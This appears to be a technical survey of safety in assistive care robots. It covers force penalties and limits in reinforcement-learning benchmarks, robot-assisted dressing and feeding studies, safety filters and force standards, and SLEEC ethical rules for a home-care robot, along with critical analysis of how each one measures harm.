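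The simulated person has 40 movable joints and average male or female proportions. The simulator gives each person one of three impairments at random. A tremor shifts the head or arm back and forth at every step by a fixed angle of up to 20°. Weakness reduces joint strength to as little as a quarter of normal, and a limited range of motion can halve how far the joints bend.

How far a real shoulder can turn depends on the position of the rest of the arm. Erickson and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on recordings of human movement to classify arm poses as possible or impossible. When a pose is impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its previous pose. This prevents contortions, but it also means the simulation can't show a robot overextending an arm. The reward penalizes force but not joint strain.

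### Force inside the reward

Written out in full, the reward at each step is a task part r_R plus a preference part r_H, which is never positive:

r = r_R + r_H

r_H = −(α₁ω₁C₁ + α₂ω₂C₂ + … + α₇ω₇C₇)

Each C is a penalty term and ω is its weight. The switch α is 1 if the term applies to the task and 0 otherwise.

| What the term penalises | Weight ω |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
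| Force away from the spot that needs help | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 newtons near that spot | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The reward includes a penalty for force, so training discourages force, and a policy with a higher total is better under these weights. However, policies that press with very different force can earn the same total. Suppose the high-force term equals the force in newtons whenever it exceeds 10. Pressing at 23 newtons for ten steps, or one second, then subtracts 0.05 × 23 × 10 = 11.5 points. Baxter averaged 108.5 points per feeding episode. A policy can reach that average with 108.5 task points and no hard contact, or with 120 task points and one second of pressing at 23 newtons in every episode.

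The weights penalize hard contact by a fixed amount but do not limit how often it may occur. To learn how often a policy exceeds 10 newtons, a researcher has to record the forces separately during testing.

The penalties also complicate comparisons with a constrained policy. If the baseline keeps them, the comparison measures the effect of adding a limit to a penalty. Switching them off makes the baseline press harder, so the constrained policy looks better. A paper that reports an "unconstrained" result on Assistive Gym should state whether the baseline kept the penalties.

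### Success by task and robot

For each robot and task, Erickson and colleagues tested the best of three training runs in 100 episodes. They report the average reward for every robot, but the success rate only for the robot with the highest reward. The table gives the rewards with a person who tries to hold still, and the success rates both with that person and with one who moves to help.

| Task | PR2 | Jaco | Baxter | Sawyer | Success, still person | Success, moving person |
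|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 55.1 | 280.8 | 225.4 | 136.8 | 54% (Jaco) | 68% (Jaco) |
| Bed bathing | 86.7 | 104.4 | 88.4 | 109.0 | 24% (Sawyer) | 81% (Jaco) |
| Feeding | 100.5 | 83.8 | 108.5 | 95.6 | 88% (Baxter) | 99% (PR2) |
| Drinking | 182.5 | 85.7 | 263.3 | 436.0 | 72% (Sawyer) | 79% (PR2) |
| Dressing | 11.5 | −17.0 | 5.6 | −27.6 | 26% (PR2) | 89% (Sawyer) |
| Arm manipulation | −162.4 | −177.5 | −228.1 | −210.6 | 8% (PR2) | not tested |

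The paper describes what happened to the person only for the arm manipulation task. The robots often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the arm and produced the large negative rewards. Although the pressure penalty was large enough to dominate the total reward, the robots did not learn to lift the arm with the flat of the tool.

The moving person is a second policy, which PPO trained together with the robot's policy on the same reward. Success rose by an average of 30.4 percentage points across the first five tasks, although the best robot changed in four of them. The gain depends on a simulated person who practised with this robot throughout training, which a new user would not have done. The simulated person also earned points for the robot's success, for example by turning an arm so that the scratcher could reach its underside.

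In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in a faster simulator inspired by Assistive Gym. They trained robots with five simulated people and then paired them with 625 others who had different impairments and preferences. Average reward fell, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to the new preferences. They had deliberately made the test hard by choosing the five training partners who cared most about the robot's speed, and the drop was much smaller when the training group was larger or more typical.

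Assistax again makes preferences part of the reward. A preference is a range of force or speed that the person likes, or a dislike of repeated poking. In feeding, preferences contribute at most 1,880 of 6,580 possible points, so a robot that ignored them could in principle still earn 71% of the maximum. The main results are average rewards, which don't show how often a robot pressed harder than a person wanted. Assistax also trades realism for speed. All bodies are rigid, and there is no dressing task because cloth is too slow to simulate.

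### Imitating the successful episodes

Tytarenko (2024), in *Reducing Risk for Assistive Reinforcement Learning Policies with Diffusion Models*, started from the observation that PPO finds some good episodes long before it performs well reliably. Tytarenko trained PPO on four Assistive Gym tasks with the Jaco arm and stopped early, after 400,000 steps for feeding and one or two million for the others. He then collected 1,000 successful episodes per task from these partially trained policies and trained a new policy to imitate them.

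The new policy is a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to the recorded actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the robot's situation at the time. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several rounds until it has a short sequence of actions for the arm.

| Task | PPO, stopped early | Diffusion policy |
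|---|---|---|
| Arm manipulation | 19% | 71% |
| Bed bathing | 2% | 12% |
| Drinking | 10% | 56% |
| Feeding | 33% | 86% |

These success rates are not comparable with those of 2019, because Tytarenko ended each episode as soon as it succeeded. The comparison also favours the new method because the baseline had not finished training. With full training, PPO reached 87% on feeding, about the same as the diffusion policy in the table. Imitating the fully trained PPO policy's successful episodes gave 98%.

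Tytarenko presents the improvement as needing no further interaction with the environment, but this holds only after the 1,000 successful episodes have been collected. At a success rate of 2%, collecting them for bed bathing takes about 50,000 attempts, of which about 49,000 fail. In simulation these failures use only computing time, but outside simulation a real person would undergo them. Tytarenko suggests saving successful episodes during training instead, but an agent that rarely succeeds will not produce many then either.

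### Risk of failure and risk of harm

The study's title refers to reducing risk, which the introduction equates with completing the task more often: "reduce the risk, or in other words, improve the success rate". A risky policy in this sense is one that often fails to complete the task. The study does not measure force or injury. A feeding episode counts as a success when 75% of the food is in the person's mouth, regardless of how hard the spoon pressed against them. The episode ends at that point, so the robot never has to withdraw the spoon.

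Harm can occur in successful episodes and in failed ones. If S stands for success, F for failure and H for a contact above 10 newtons, then

P(H) = P(S) × P(H | S) + P(F) × P(H | F)

where P(H | S) is the share of successful episodes with a hard contact. Imitation raised P(S) for feeding from 33% to 86%. What that does to P(H) depends on the other two shares, which nobody measured. The next table tries two invented pairs of values and assumes that imitation leaves them unchanged.

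| Where hard contact happens | P(H given S) | P(H given F) | P(H) at 33% success | P(H) at 86% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in successes | 30% | 3% | 12% | 26% |
| Mostly in failures | 3% | 30% | 21% | 7% |

The published success rates don't show whether most failures are spoons that stop short of the mouth or collisions. If most are spoons that stop short, the failed episodes are the gentle ones, and a policy that succeeds more often also hurts the person more often. In the table's first row, the risk of failure falls from 67% to 14% while the risk of a hard contact more than doubles. If most failures are collisions, imitating the successful episodes also makes the robot gentler.

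Selecting episodes by success alone keeps every rough success as a training example. The same procedure could also discard episodes in which the force exceeded 10 newtons. The diffusion policy would then imitate only gentle successes, but it might still press too hard in situations the remaining episodes do not cover.

### E2-CARE: limits on prepared skills

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) scores safety separately from success. Its system, E2-CARE, enforces constraints while the robot carries out skills that engineers have programmed or trained beforehand, such as bringing a spoon to a mouth or cutting food. It does not train a constrained policy.

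The constraints depend on the situation. A robot that holds a knife near a person must turn the blade away, and a robot that feeds someone watching television should not block their view. *Hard* constraints, such as a minimum distance from people, are fixed in advance. *Soft* constraints come from a language model, which receives the task, the user's wishes and a map of the objects and people in the room.

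A filter then corrects the robot's commands, as a shield does. For a minimum distance it uses

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

so that h is negative when the robot is too close. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that grows with h and is 0 at h = 0. Suppose the minimum is 10 centimetres and α(h) is simply h per second. At 30 centimetres from the person the arm may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second, at 15 centimetres at up to 5, and at 10 centimetres it may not come any closer. Among the permitted commands u, the filter picks the one that minimises

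‖u − u_cmd‖² + s₁² + s₂² + …

Here u_cmd is the command from the prepared skill, and each s is the amount by which the filter relaxes one soft constraint. Hard constraints cannot be relaxed. The filter can also change a command only up to a limit, so if a skill drives the arm towards a person fast enough, there may be no command that satisfies both that limit and the minimum distance.

Wu and colleagues tested E2-CARE on feeding, meal preparation, bathing and grooming in 130 simulated households, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. They summarise the results as about 95% task success (the robot completed the task without a collision) and about 80% constraint satisfaction (the share of time steps at which the robot kept all constraints). The table gives constraint satisfaction for one robot arm, the Kinova Gen3, in eight scenarios.

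| Scenario | Skills without constraints | E2-CARE | E2-CARE with perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 34.8% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Feeding, dining with others | 35.8% | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Cooking near the person | 45.8% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 30.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 33.6% | 75.2% | 83.1% |
| Bathing in bed | 41.6% | 65.9% | 73.5% |
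| Combing, person watching television | 38.4% | 87.0% | 96.6% |
| Combing, person talking to a caregiver | 33.3% | 85.3% | 95.7% |

The first two columns of figures compare the same skills with and without constraints, so the large difference in every scenario comes from the constraints, not from better skills. Results are weakest for bathing, where both scenarios fall below the range of 82.8% to 96.1% that the paper's text gives for E2-CARE. In bed bathing, about a quarter of the steps violate constraints even with perfect perception. Results also vary with the hardware, and two arms with more restricted movement achieved only about 75% success and 55% constraint satisfaction.

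It is hard to tell from a satisfaction rate of 80% how much danger there was, because a step counts as a violation whether the arm blocks the television or points a knife at somebody. The rate is also measured over steps rather than episodes. If an episode has 200 steps, an 80% rate means an average of 40 violating steps per episode, which could be spread across every episode or fill one episode in five. The success rate is more informative about collisions. An episode with a collision cannot count as a success, so at 95% success, at most one episode in twenty contained a collision.

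Neither figure covers how hard the robot presses. The constraints can refer to distance, region, orientation and speed, but not to force. For tests with real people, Wu and colleagues switched to a separate force-sensitive controller when the spoon reached the mouth, and an emergency stop halted the robot if the force exceeded a preset limit.

Five people took part in each of those tests. When the robot fed them with other people present, they rated it safer and better behaved with the constraints than without. In the cooking test, where the robot held a knife, the researchers left out the unconstrained version for safety reasons, so the high ratings have no baseline. The participants were 20 to 26 years old, so their ratings are a poor guide to how frightened a frail person would be. The team also notes that the filter's guarantee holds only as far as the robot perceives the scene correctly.

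### Scoring contact with a soft body

He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, measure what E2-CARE leaves out. Their simulated person lies on a nursing bed and has soft tissue over a jointed skeleton. When the robot presses on the forearm, the tissue dents and the arm may move. To make the dents realistic, they had a robot push on the forearm and abdomen of a medical training manikin and adjusted the simulation until its forces matched those measured on the manikin. They reused the forearm's settings for the upper arm instead of calibrating it separately.

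The seven tasks are parts of a bath: touching, pushing or scrubbing the forearm, and touching or scrubbing the upper arm and the abdomen. Alongside task success, the benchmark records four measures that the robot cannot see:

- the peak force during contact
- how close the person's joints come to their limits
- the share of time the robot is in motion, as a sign of smooth or halting movement
- how much the force fluctuates within an episode

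A *safety gate* then checks whether a successful robot touched the correct body part and kept its peak force within 35 newtons on the arm or 21 on the abdomen. These limits are 35% of published thresholds for the onset of pain.

He and colleagues ran three existing methods for 140 episodes each. They trained none of them under a constraint, and applied the gate afterwards to the recorded episodes. The first method is a *state machine*, in which a language model chooses among scripted movements on the basis of one initial photograph. It succeeded in 102 episodes (72.9%) but passed the gate in only 79 (56.4%). It exceeded the force limit in 36 episodes altogether, so the rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

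| State machine | No excess force recorded | Force above the gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 79 | 23 | 102 |
| Task failed | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Total | 104 | 36 | 140 |

The risk in Tytarenko's sense is 38 out of 140 episodes, or 27%. The risk of excessive force is 36 out of 140, or 26%. Only 13 episodes belong to both groups, so a success rate would have counted the other 23 episodes with excessive force as successes.

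VoxPoser, which plans movements from a three-dimensional map of desirable and undesirable positions, used too little force. Its median peak force was 1.46 newtons, against 19.48 for the state machine. All 39 of its successes passed the gate, but they made up only 27.9% of its episodes. On the forearm, it reached the correct place in 57 of 60 episodes but completed the task in only 20, mostly because it moved too weakly to push or scrub. The third method, π0.5, is a general-purpose robot policy that had not been trained on care tasks. It completed the task in one of 140 episodes, and whenever it touched the person, it touched the wrong part of the body.

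The choice of 35% affects the state machine's score a good deal. The state machine passes in 35.0% of episodes with the gate at 20% of the pain threshold and in 72.1% with the gate at the threshold, which means that one successful episode went beyond the published onset of pain. VoxPoser's score is the same at every gate setting.

The gate does not check the person's joints. In a typical pushing episode, both the state machine and VoxPoser moved an arm about 0.02° past a joint limit. That is too little to matter, but a policy could pass the gate while bending an arm much further. He and colleagues also suggest that stop-and-start movement might make a person anxious. The state machine was in motion 79% of the time and VoxPoser 88%, but nobody has tested whether people would find either distressing.

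## Robot-assisted dressing under a force limit

A robot can hurt someone without touching them if a sleeve snags on their elbow and the robot keeps pulling. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) limited that pulling force and tested the method on people. Their robot starts with the garment already in its grip and draws one sleeve over the hand, past the elbow and up to the shoulder while the person keeps the arm still.

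The safety requirement is f_t < τ at every step t, where f_t is the force on the person and τ is the limit. The sensor sits in the robot's wrist, so it measures the pull on the gripper as a stand-in for the force on the person's arm. It would miss a tight cuff that squeezes the arm evenly from all sides, because this produces no net pull.

### A policy from simulation and a force model from real arms

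Sun and colleagues trained vision and force separately because simulators reproduce the shapes of garments realistically enough, but not the forces of cloth on a body. Simulated garments often stretch more and rub less than real ones. A policy trained the usual way, in simulation with force as the cost, could therefore stay within the limit in simulation but exceed it on a real arm.

The vision policy, π^v, was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation on many body shapes, arm poses and garments. Its input is a *point cloud*, a set of points that a depth camera measures on the surfaces of the arm and the garment, plus one point for the gripper. Each action moves and turns the gripper slightly. The reward increases with the length of arm that the sleeve covers. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the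 reward's smaller terms as penalties for coming too close to the person or using excessive force. The vision-only baseline therefore has no force limit, but its training discouraged high simulated forces.

The force model, d, is a neural network that predicts the force at the next step from the point cloud, the last five force readings and a proposed action. Sun and colleagues trained it on 264 dressing trials with 11 people. In a third of these trials, the robot mixed random movements into the vision policy's actions, so the training data also covered what happens when the robot moves differently.

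This meant that people had to undergo some hard pulls so that the model could learn to predict them. The project's web page, *Force Constrained Visual Policy*, reproduces the script that Sun, Wang and colleagues read to participants. It warned that the robot might pull or tug them and asked them to try not to move if it did.

### How the robot chooses an action

At each step the robot looks for the action a that

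maximises π^v(a | o)

subject to d(o, F, a) ≤ τ

where o is the current point cloud, F is the list of recent forces, and π^v(a | o) measures how likely the vision policy is to choose a. Unlike in a CMDP, the limit applies to one action at a time, and the vision policy stays as it was.

Solving this problem exactly is hard because both functions are neural networks. The robot therefore samples a set of actions, most from the vision policy and the rest at random. It discards those with a predicted force above the limit and carries out the remaining action that is most likely under the vision policy. If every sampled action has a predicted force above the limit, it carries out the one with the lowest predicted force.

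Suppose the limit is 5.4 newtons, the edge of the sleeve has reached the elbow, and the last five readings have climbed from 2.8 to 4.9 newtons. The robot samples five actions, with these invented values:

| Action | Likelihood under the vision policy, relative to the top action | Predicted force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull 2 cm towards the shoulder | 1.00 | 6.8 N | discarded |
| Pull 1 cm towards the shoulder | 0.70 | 5.9 N | discarded |
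| Pull 1 cm and lower the gripper | 0.40 | 4.8 N | carried out |
| Move sideways round the elbow | 0.15 | 4.1 N | allowed |
| Back off 1 cm | 0.02 | 2.3 N | allowed |

The vision policy alone would most likely keep pulling straight ahead. With the limit, the robot still pulls but lowers the gripper, which may free the cloth. Backing off would be gentlest, but the rule does not favor lower forces once they are below the limit. In simulation, the method exceeded the limit by the least on average, but its median force was, according to the project page, slightly higher than that of two of the alternatives.

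The robot can still exceed the force limit if the model underestimates the force or if every sampled action is too forceful. If the prediction for the chosen action is 1 newton too low, the person feels 5.8 newtons. Sun and colleagues suggest a buffer to allow for such errors. For example, filtering at 4.4 newtons would have made the robot move the gripper sideways round the elbow. If the robot had sampled only the first two actions in the table, it would have carried out the second, with a predicted force of 5.9 newtons. In the study with people, no sampled action met the limit in about 4% of steps.

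### Results in simulation

Sun and colleagues first tested the method by moving it from one simulator to another. Simulator A played the role of simulation, and simulator B, with different physical settings, played the role of the real world. The tests covered 45 body shapes in each of four ranges of arm pose, with a hospital gown and four cardigans. The team measured safety as the average excess over the limit,

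(1/T) × Σ max(0, f_t − τ)

where T is the number of steps. The limit was 40 in the simulator's own units, which do not correspond to newtons.

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average excess force | Training episodes in simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy with force limit | 74% | 2.65 | 225 |
| Vision policy alone | 77% | 45.45 | 0 |
| Force model alone | 51% | 36.10 | 225 |
| Vision and force, with a force penalty | 58% | 7.51 | 7,987 |
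| Vision policy with learned corrections | 77% | 24.60 | 8,190 |
| Vision and force, SAC-Lagrangian | 52% | 4.83 | 8,278 |

Adding the force limit to the vision policy cut excess force by 94% and reduced the share of the arm dressed by three percentage points. The latter reduction is small compared with the standard deviation within each method, which was around 30 points.

SAC-Lagrangian combines the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm with the Lagrange multiplier λ. It kept the excess nearly as low but dressed only about half the arm, and it needed 37 times as many episodes in simulator B. At that rate, training on real people would take thousands of dressing trials, many of them with a policy that had not yet learned the limit.

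The method that used only a force model chose the gentlest of a range of forward movements, yet it exceeded the force limit by almost as much as the vision policy alone. A force model can only compare the candidate movements it is given, and after a bad approach to the elbow, all the forward movements may apply high force.

### Results with people

In the human study, the robot dressed ten new participants, aged 19 to 36, in a short-sleeved hospital gown and a long-sleeved cardigan. Each person had 24 trials, eight each with the force-limited policy, the vision policy alone, and the vision policy with random actions mixed in. The force limit was 5.4 newtons. A trial ended early if the force passed 15 newtons or the participant asked to stop.

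The force limit improved both safety and success. The force-limited policy dressed 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for each baseline. It exceeded the limit by an average of 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 newtons for the two baselines.

Sun and colleagues attribute the better dressing to fewer snags. On real arms, the vision policy often pulled in a direction that snagged the garment on the person. The force then rose and the sleeve stopped moving, so actions that avoided high force also tended to avoid snags. Hard contact in this study seems to have happened mostly in failures. Nobody had measured whether it happened mostly in successes or failures for the feeding policies in Assistive Gym.

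Making a system safer can also make it less successful. In simulation, giving the force model a longer history of readings reduced both violations and the share of the arm dressed. The team attributes this to a more accurate model ruling out more actions, which leaves the policy less choice. A much lower force limit could have the same effect, since dressing always takes some force. The human study tested only one limit, so it doesn't show where a stricter one would begin to reduce success.

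The average excess also does not show how large the worst violations were. An average of 0.089 newtons could come from a tiny excess at every step, or from a 15-newton pull at one step in 108. The published force distribution shows most readings below the limit and some above it, so the requirement that f_t < τ at every step was not met.

Sun (2024), in *Leveraging Vision, Force Sensing, and Language Feedback for Deformable Object Manipulation*, reports that the vision policy dressed 86% of the arm on average in an earlier study of 425 trials with 17 people. The later study used only the most difficult garments and poses from the earlier one, which explains the lower figure of 71%. The ten-point gain from the force limit therefore applies to difficult cases and may be smaller in easy ones.

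After each trial, participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot had dressed them successfully, that its force was appropriate, and that the process was comfortable. The force-limited policy had a median rating of 6, or "agree", on all three. Its ratings were significantly higher than both baselines' on every statement, although some medians were equal.

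### Dressing an arm that moves

These results depend on people holding still, which someone with a tremor or a tired arm may be unable to do. In an earlier test with one participant, Sun found that the vision policy still worked after the person bent the elbow inwards by 5 degrees but failed at 10. The robot had recorded the arm's position before the trial and kept using that record while the sleeve hid the arm.

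Hao and colleagues, from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, dropped the assumption of a still arm. They also replaced the force limit with a penalty. They first ran a vision policy on eight people who moved their arms, for 192 trials in all. They then retrained the policy on the recordings, with force readings as an additional input. The reward at each step was

r = r_progress − 0.1 × min(1, f / 8)²

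where f is the force in newtons. The progress term comes from a neural network trained to compare pairs of camera images. A vision-language model supplied half of the training labels by judging which image showed the jacket further on. The other half simply assumed that the later image in a trial was better.

The penalty is 0.025 at 4 newtons and 0.1 at 8 newtons or more. A pull of 16 newtons therefore gets the same penalty as one of 8, although 95% of the forces in the recordings were at or below 8 newtons. In the human study, the team also stopped any trial in which the force exceeded 18 newtons.

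In simulated tests with moving arms, the new policy covered 64% of the upper arm, compared with 37% for the force-limited policy and 36% for the vision policy alone. The force limit had almost no effect on dressing. Hao and colleagues explain that a force prediction is less useful when the arm may move before the next step, because the person's own movement can tighten the garment.

They then tested the policies on 12 people aged 21 to 39, using two garments with long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch. The participants scratched their heads, waved, used a phone or made other movements while the robot dressed them. In 168 trials, the new policy dressed 85% of the whole arm on average. It did worst when people lowered the arm, averaging 60%. Some of them pulled the sleeve and the gripper down with the arm, which the robot's actions cannot fully prevent.

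Participants generally agreed that the new policy dressed them successfully, comfortably and with appropriate force, while median ratings for the two older policies were 4 or 5. They also rated its robustness to their movements. The differences between the new policy and the older ones were statistically significant on every question, except for the difference in robustness between the new policy and the vision policy.

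For the human trials, Hao and colleagues report participants' opinions of the force but no measured forces. Their results show that success and comfort improved together, but not whether the robot pulled with less force. A person may rate a firm pull as appropriate if it gets the sleeve on quickly.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group in Hong Kong, also studied moving arms in *Dressing in Motion*. They trained a policy to imitate 210 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot, and used a camera to follow the arm. The policy receives no force readings. Nine participants went through 36 trials with each method. The new policy dressed 88% of the arm on average, and the participants rated it more comfortable than the alternatives. The robot's safety threshold for force was 120 newtons, eight times the stopping force in the 2023 study at Carnegie Mellon.

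### Picking an object from a palm

Dressing forces mostly reach the body through cloth. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied direct contact in a task where a robot picks a small object, such as a screw, from a person's open palm. They limited the *normal force*, the part perpendicular to the palm, to 50 newtons. They trained their policy with SAC in simulation, where a flat 0.5-kilogram plate represented the hand.

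The policy earns a bonus of 500 points for reaching the object and a safety reward that depends on the contact force F. The paper defines the safety reward separately for forces below and above the limit:

50 × (1 − F/50) if F ≤ 50

−50 × (F − 50)/50 if F > 50

Both expressions simplify to 50 − F, so nothing special happens at 50 newtons. The final version gives this reward a weight of 2. Leaving aside smaller terms for smooth movement and approach speed, a contact is worth

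500 + 2 × (50 − F) = 600 − 2F

points. That is 580 at 10 newtons and 480 at 60 newtons, and the value stays positive up to 300 newtons. The training method is therefore a fixed penalty of two points per newton, and the limit serves only to count violations afterwards.

The penalty nevertheless worked well in simulation. With a reward for reaching alone, the policy exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of episodes. Adding the safety reward with a weight of 1 cut this to 13%, with no change in completion time. A weight of 2 made the robot overly cautious until the researchers added the terms for smoothness and approach speed. They then compared this final version with two constrained methods over 1,000 simulated episodes:

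| Method | Success rate | Mean contact force | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 N | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 14.8 N | 1 |
| CPO | 33.3% | 6.1 N | 7 |

The paper's violation rates do not match its counts. For example, it lists one violation in 1,000 as 0.20% instead of 0.1%. By the counts, ContactRL was as safe as SAC-Lagrangian and completed the task far more often. This task needs only a gentle touch, so a penalty can discourage force without making the task impossible. Mulkana and colleagues chose the weights after comparing five versions of the reward, and a different task would probably need new weights.

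For tests with people they added a filter that slows the gripper whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. With a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, this caps its speed at about 0.8 metres per second. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the cap guarantees a force below 50 newtons, but that depends on how far the hand and gripper give way. The average force needed to stop a moving object equals its energy divided by the stopping distance:

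0.30 J / 0.010 m = 30 N

0.30 J / 0.005 m = 60 N

The average force stays below 50 newtons only if the stopping distance is more than 6 millimetres, and the peak force will be higher. The calculation also leaves out any push from the motors after the gripper has stopped, which may occur.

The measured forces were much lower than this worst case. In 360 trials with 12 healthy participants, every peak was below 10 newtons and 95% were below 7. Mulkana and colleagues did not test an unfiltered policy on people, so the effects of training and the filter cannot be separated. They had also told participants to be careful, and some participants moved their hands to help the robot pick up the object. The researchers did not collect comfort ratings, which they leave to future work.

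### Where a force limit comes from

Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon chose 5.4 newtons based on the forces in their own safe, successful trials, and expected participants to find it comfortable. Mulkana and colleagues took their figure of 50 newtons from earlier research on contact between robots and people. Neither figure came from measurements on the frail people a care robot would serve.

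Published standards are another source of force limits, but the best-known figures are for factories. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, covers robots that share a workspace with people. Its limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body are based on studies of when pressure begins to hurt. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, its content is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, and The Robot Report also says the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed it. The American National Standards Institute still sells the 2016 specification with the new standards in a package titled *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*.

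The scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person (ISO, 2025). A separate standard, ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots.

A limit set at the onset of pain would also permit far more force than these dressing studies did. He and colleagues based their force gate for the arm on a pain threshold of 100 newtons, nearly 20 times the dressing limit of 5.4 newtons. If Sun and colleagues had set their limit at 100 newtons, even their vision-only baseline would have stayed within it, because they stopped any trial that reached 15 newtons.

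A healthy worker usually feels pain before being injured, so a force limit below the pain threshold also protects the skin. The same limit may not protect a frail person. Thin, dry skin can tear under a force that would barely hurt a younger adult, and nerve damage can dull pain. A person with dementia may feel pain but be unable to report it.

The direction of the force and the area it acts on also matter. Pain tests usually press straight into the body, while a sleeve drags sideways across the skin. A pull of 5.4 newtons spread over 20 square centimetres of arm exerts 2.7 kilopascals of pressure. If a folded hem concentrates the same pull on one square centimetre, the pressure rises to 54 kilopascals, but the force reading at the robot's wrist would be the same.

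Comfort ratings could help to set a lower limit, but the Carnegie Mellon researchers evaluated their 2023 and 2025 policies only on people aged 39 or younger. Sun and colleagues expect their force model to work for older people if it is trained on trials with them. The model could then predict the pull on an older person's arm, but choosing a safe τ would also require evidence of how much pull that person's skin can bear.

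## A home-care robot with written norms and blocked actions

A robot that works in someone's bedroom must keep its pulls within a force limit, which a wrist sensor can check, and respect the person's privacy, which no sensor can check. Researchers at the University of York have worked on turning principles such as privacy into rules that a program can test, and on planning and learning methods for robots that move around people at home.

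The main example is ALMI, a project in which TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The team worked with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona to choose two jobs for the robot: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or in a fire.

### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a team gets from a principle to a rule. The five adjectives in the title give the rules their name, SLEEC. A rule has the form

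when *event* then *response* within *time*, unless *exception* then *other response*

Only the event and the response are compulsory, and a rule can have several exceptions.

The people who draft the rules include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. They start from a list of what the robot can sense and do, then choose the principles that matter for those abilities, such as the user's autonomy. A program can't test for autonomy, so before writing the rule they pick a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for it. The proxy might be the user's assent, which the robot can obtain by asking and recognising the spoken answer.

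Sometimes a rule requires an ability that the robot lacks. The team must then add the ability or change the rule. If neither works, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome.

They give three rules for ALMI:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | it is mealtime | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied: remind them later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
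| R3 | a person is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

### How tools find a conflict

Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. R2 requires a call by minute 3, while R3 forbids any call before minute 4, so no robot can obey both. More generally, if the ban on calling lasts B minutes and the alarm sounds s minutes after the fall, the robot has time for a permitted call only if

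s + 2 > B

With B = 4, the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which always leaves at least a minute for the call. (They give the original ban as four minutes in the rule and three in their discussion of it, but the rules conflict either way.)

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds such pairs automatically. It translates the rules into a formal model of event sequences, in which a "tock" marks each passing minute. A program called a *model checker* then searches all the sequences the model allows for one in which the two rules leave the robot no permitted way to continue. SLEEC-TK also reports rules that are redundant because obeying another rule always satisfies them.

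A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must remain able to do. It finds a worse fault in the ALMI rules. An unconscious person can't assent, so R3 blocks the call when the person may need it most. The revised R3 forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person responds.

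A corrected rule can still fail when it is translated into the robot's software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a run-time check for the revised R3 that blocks the call for help unless the person assents or a more urgent rule applies. If a programmer followed that description literally, the robot would again fail to call for help when the person is unconscious.

The last stage of the York process is meant to catch such errors by checking a model of the robot's control software against the rules. In one example, the engineers let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool returns a sequence of events that breaks R3. After a fall, the robot takes three minutes to stop fetching ingredients and two more to obtain the person's assent and call, so the call is one minute late.

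### The curtain rule

A widely used SLEEC example comes from a 2022 paper by Beverley Townsend of York and colleagues. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) discuss a version with a second exception in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*. In this version, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

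Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless", which logicians interpret in several ways, with a chain of "if" and "else". The result covers four cases:

| | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | open | open |
| Undressed | keep closed and explain | open |

To apply the rule, the robot has to determine whether the user is dressed. Assadi and Inverardi let each user score types of clothing and set a threshold for the total. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, so a user wearing both counts as dressed. A user wearing a hat and either one or two socks scores 0.23, which is below the threshold.

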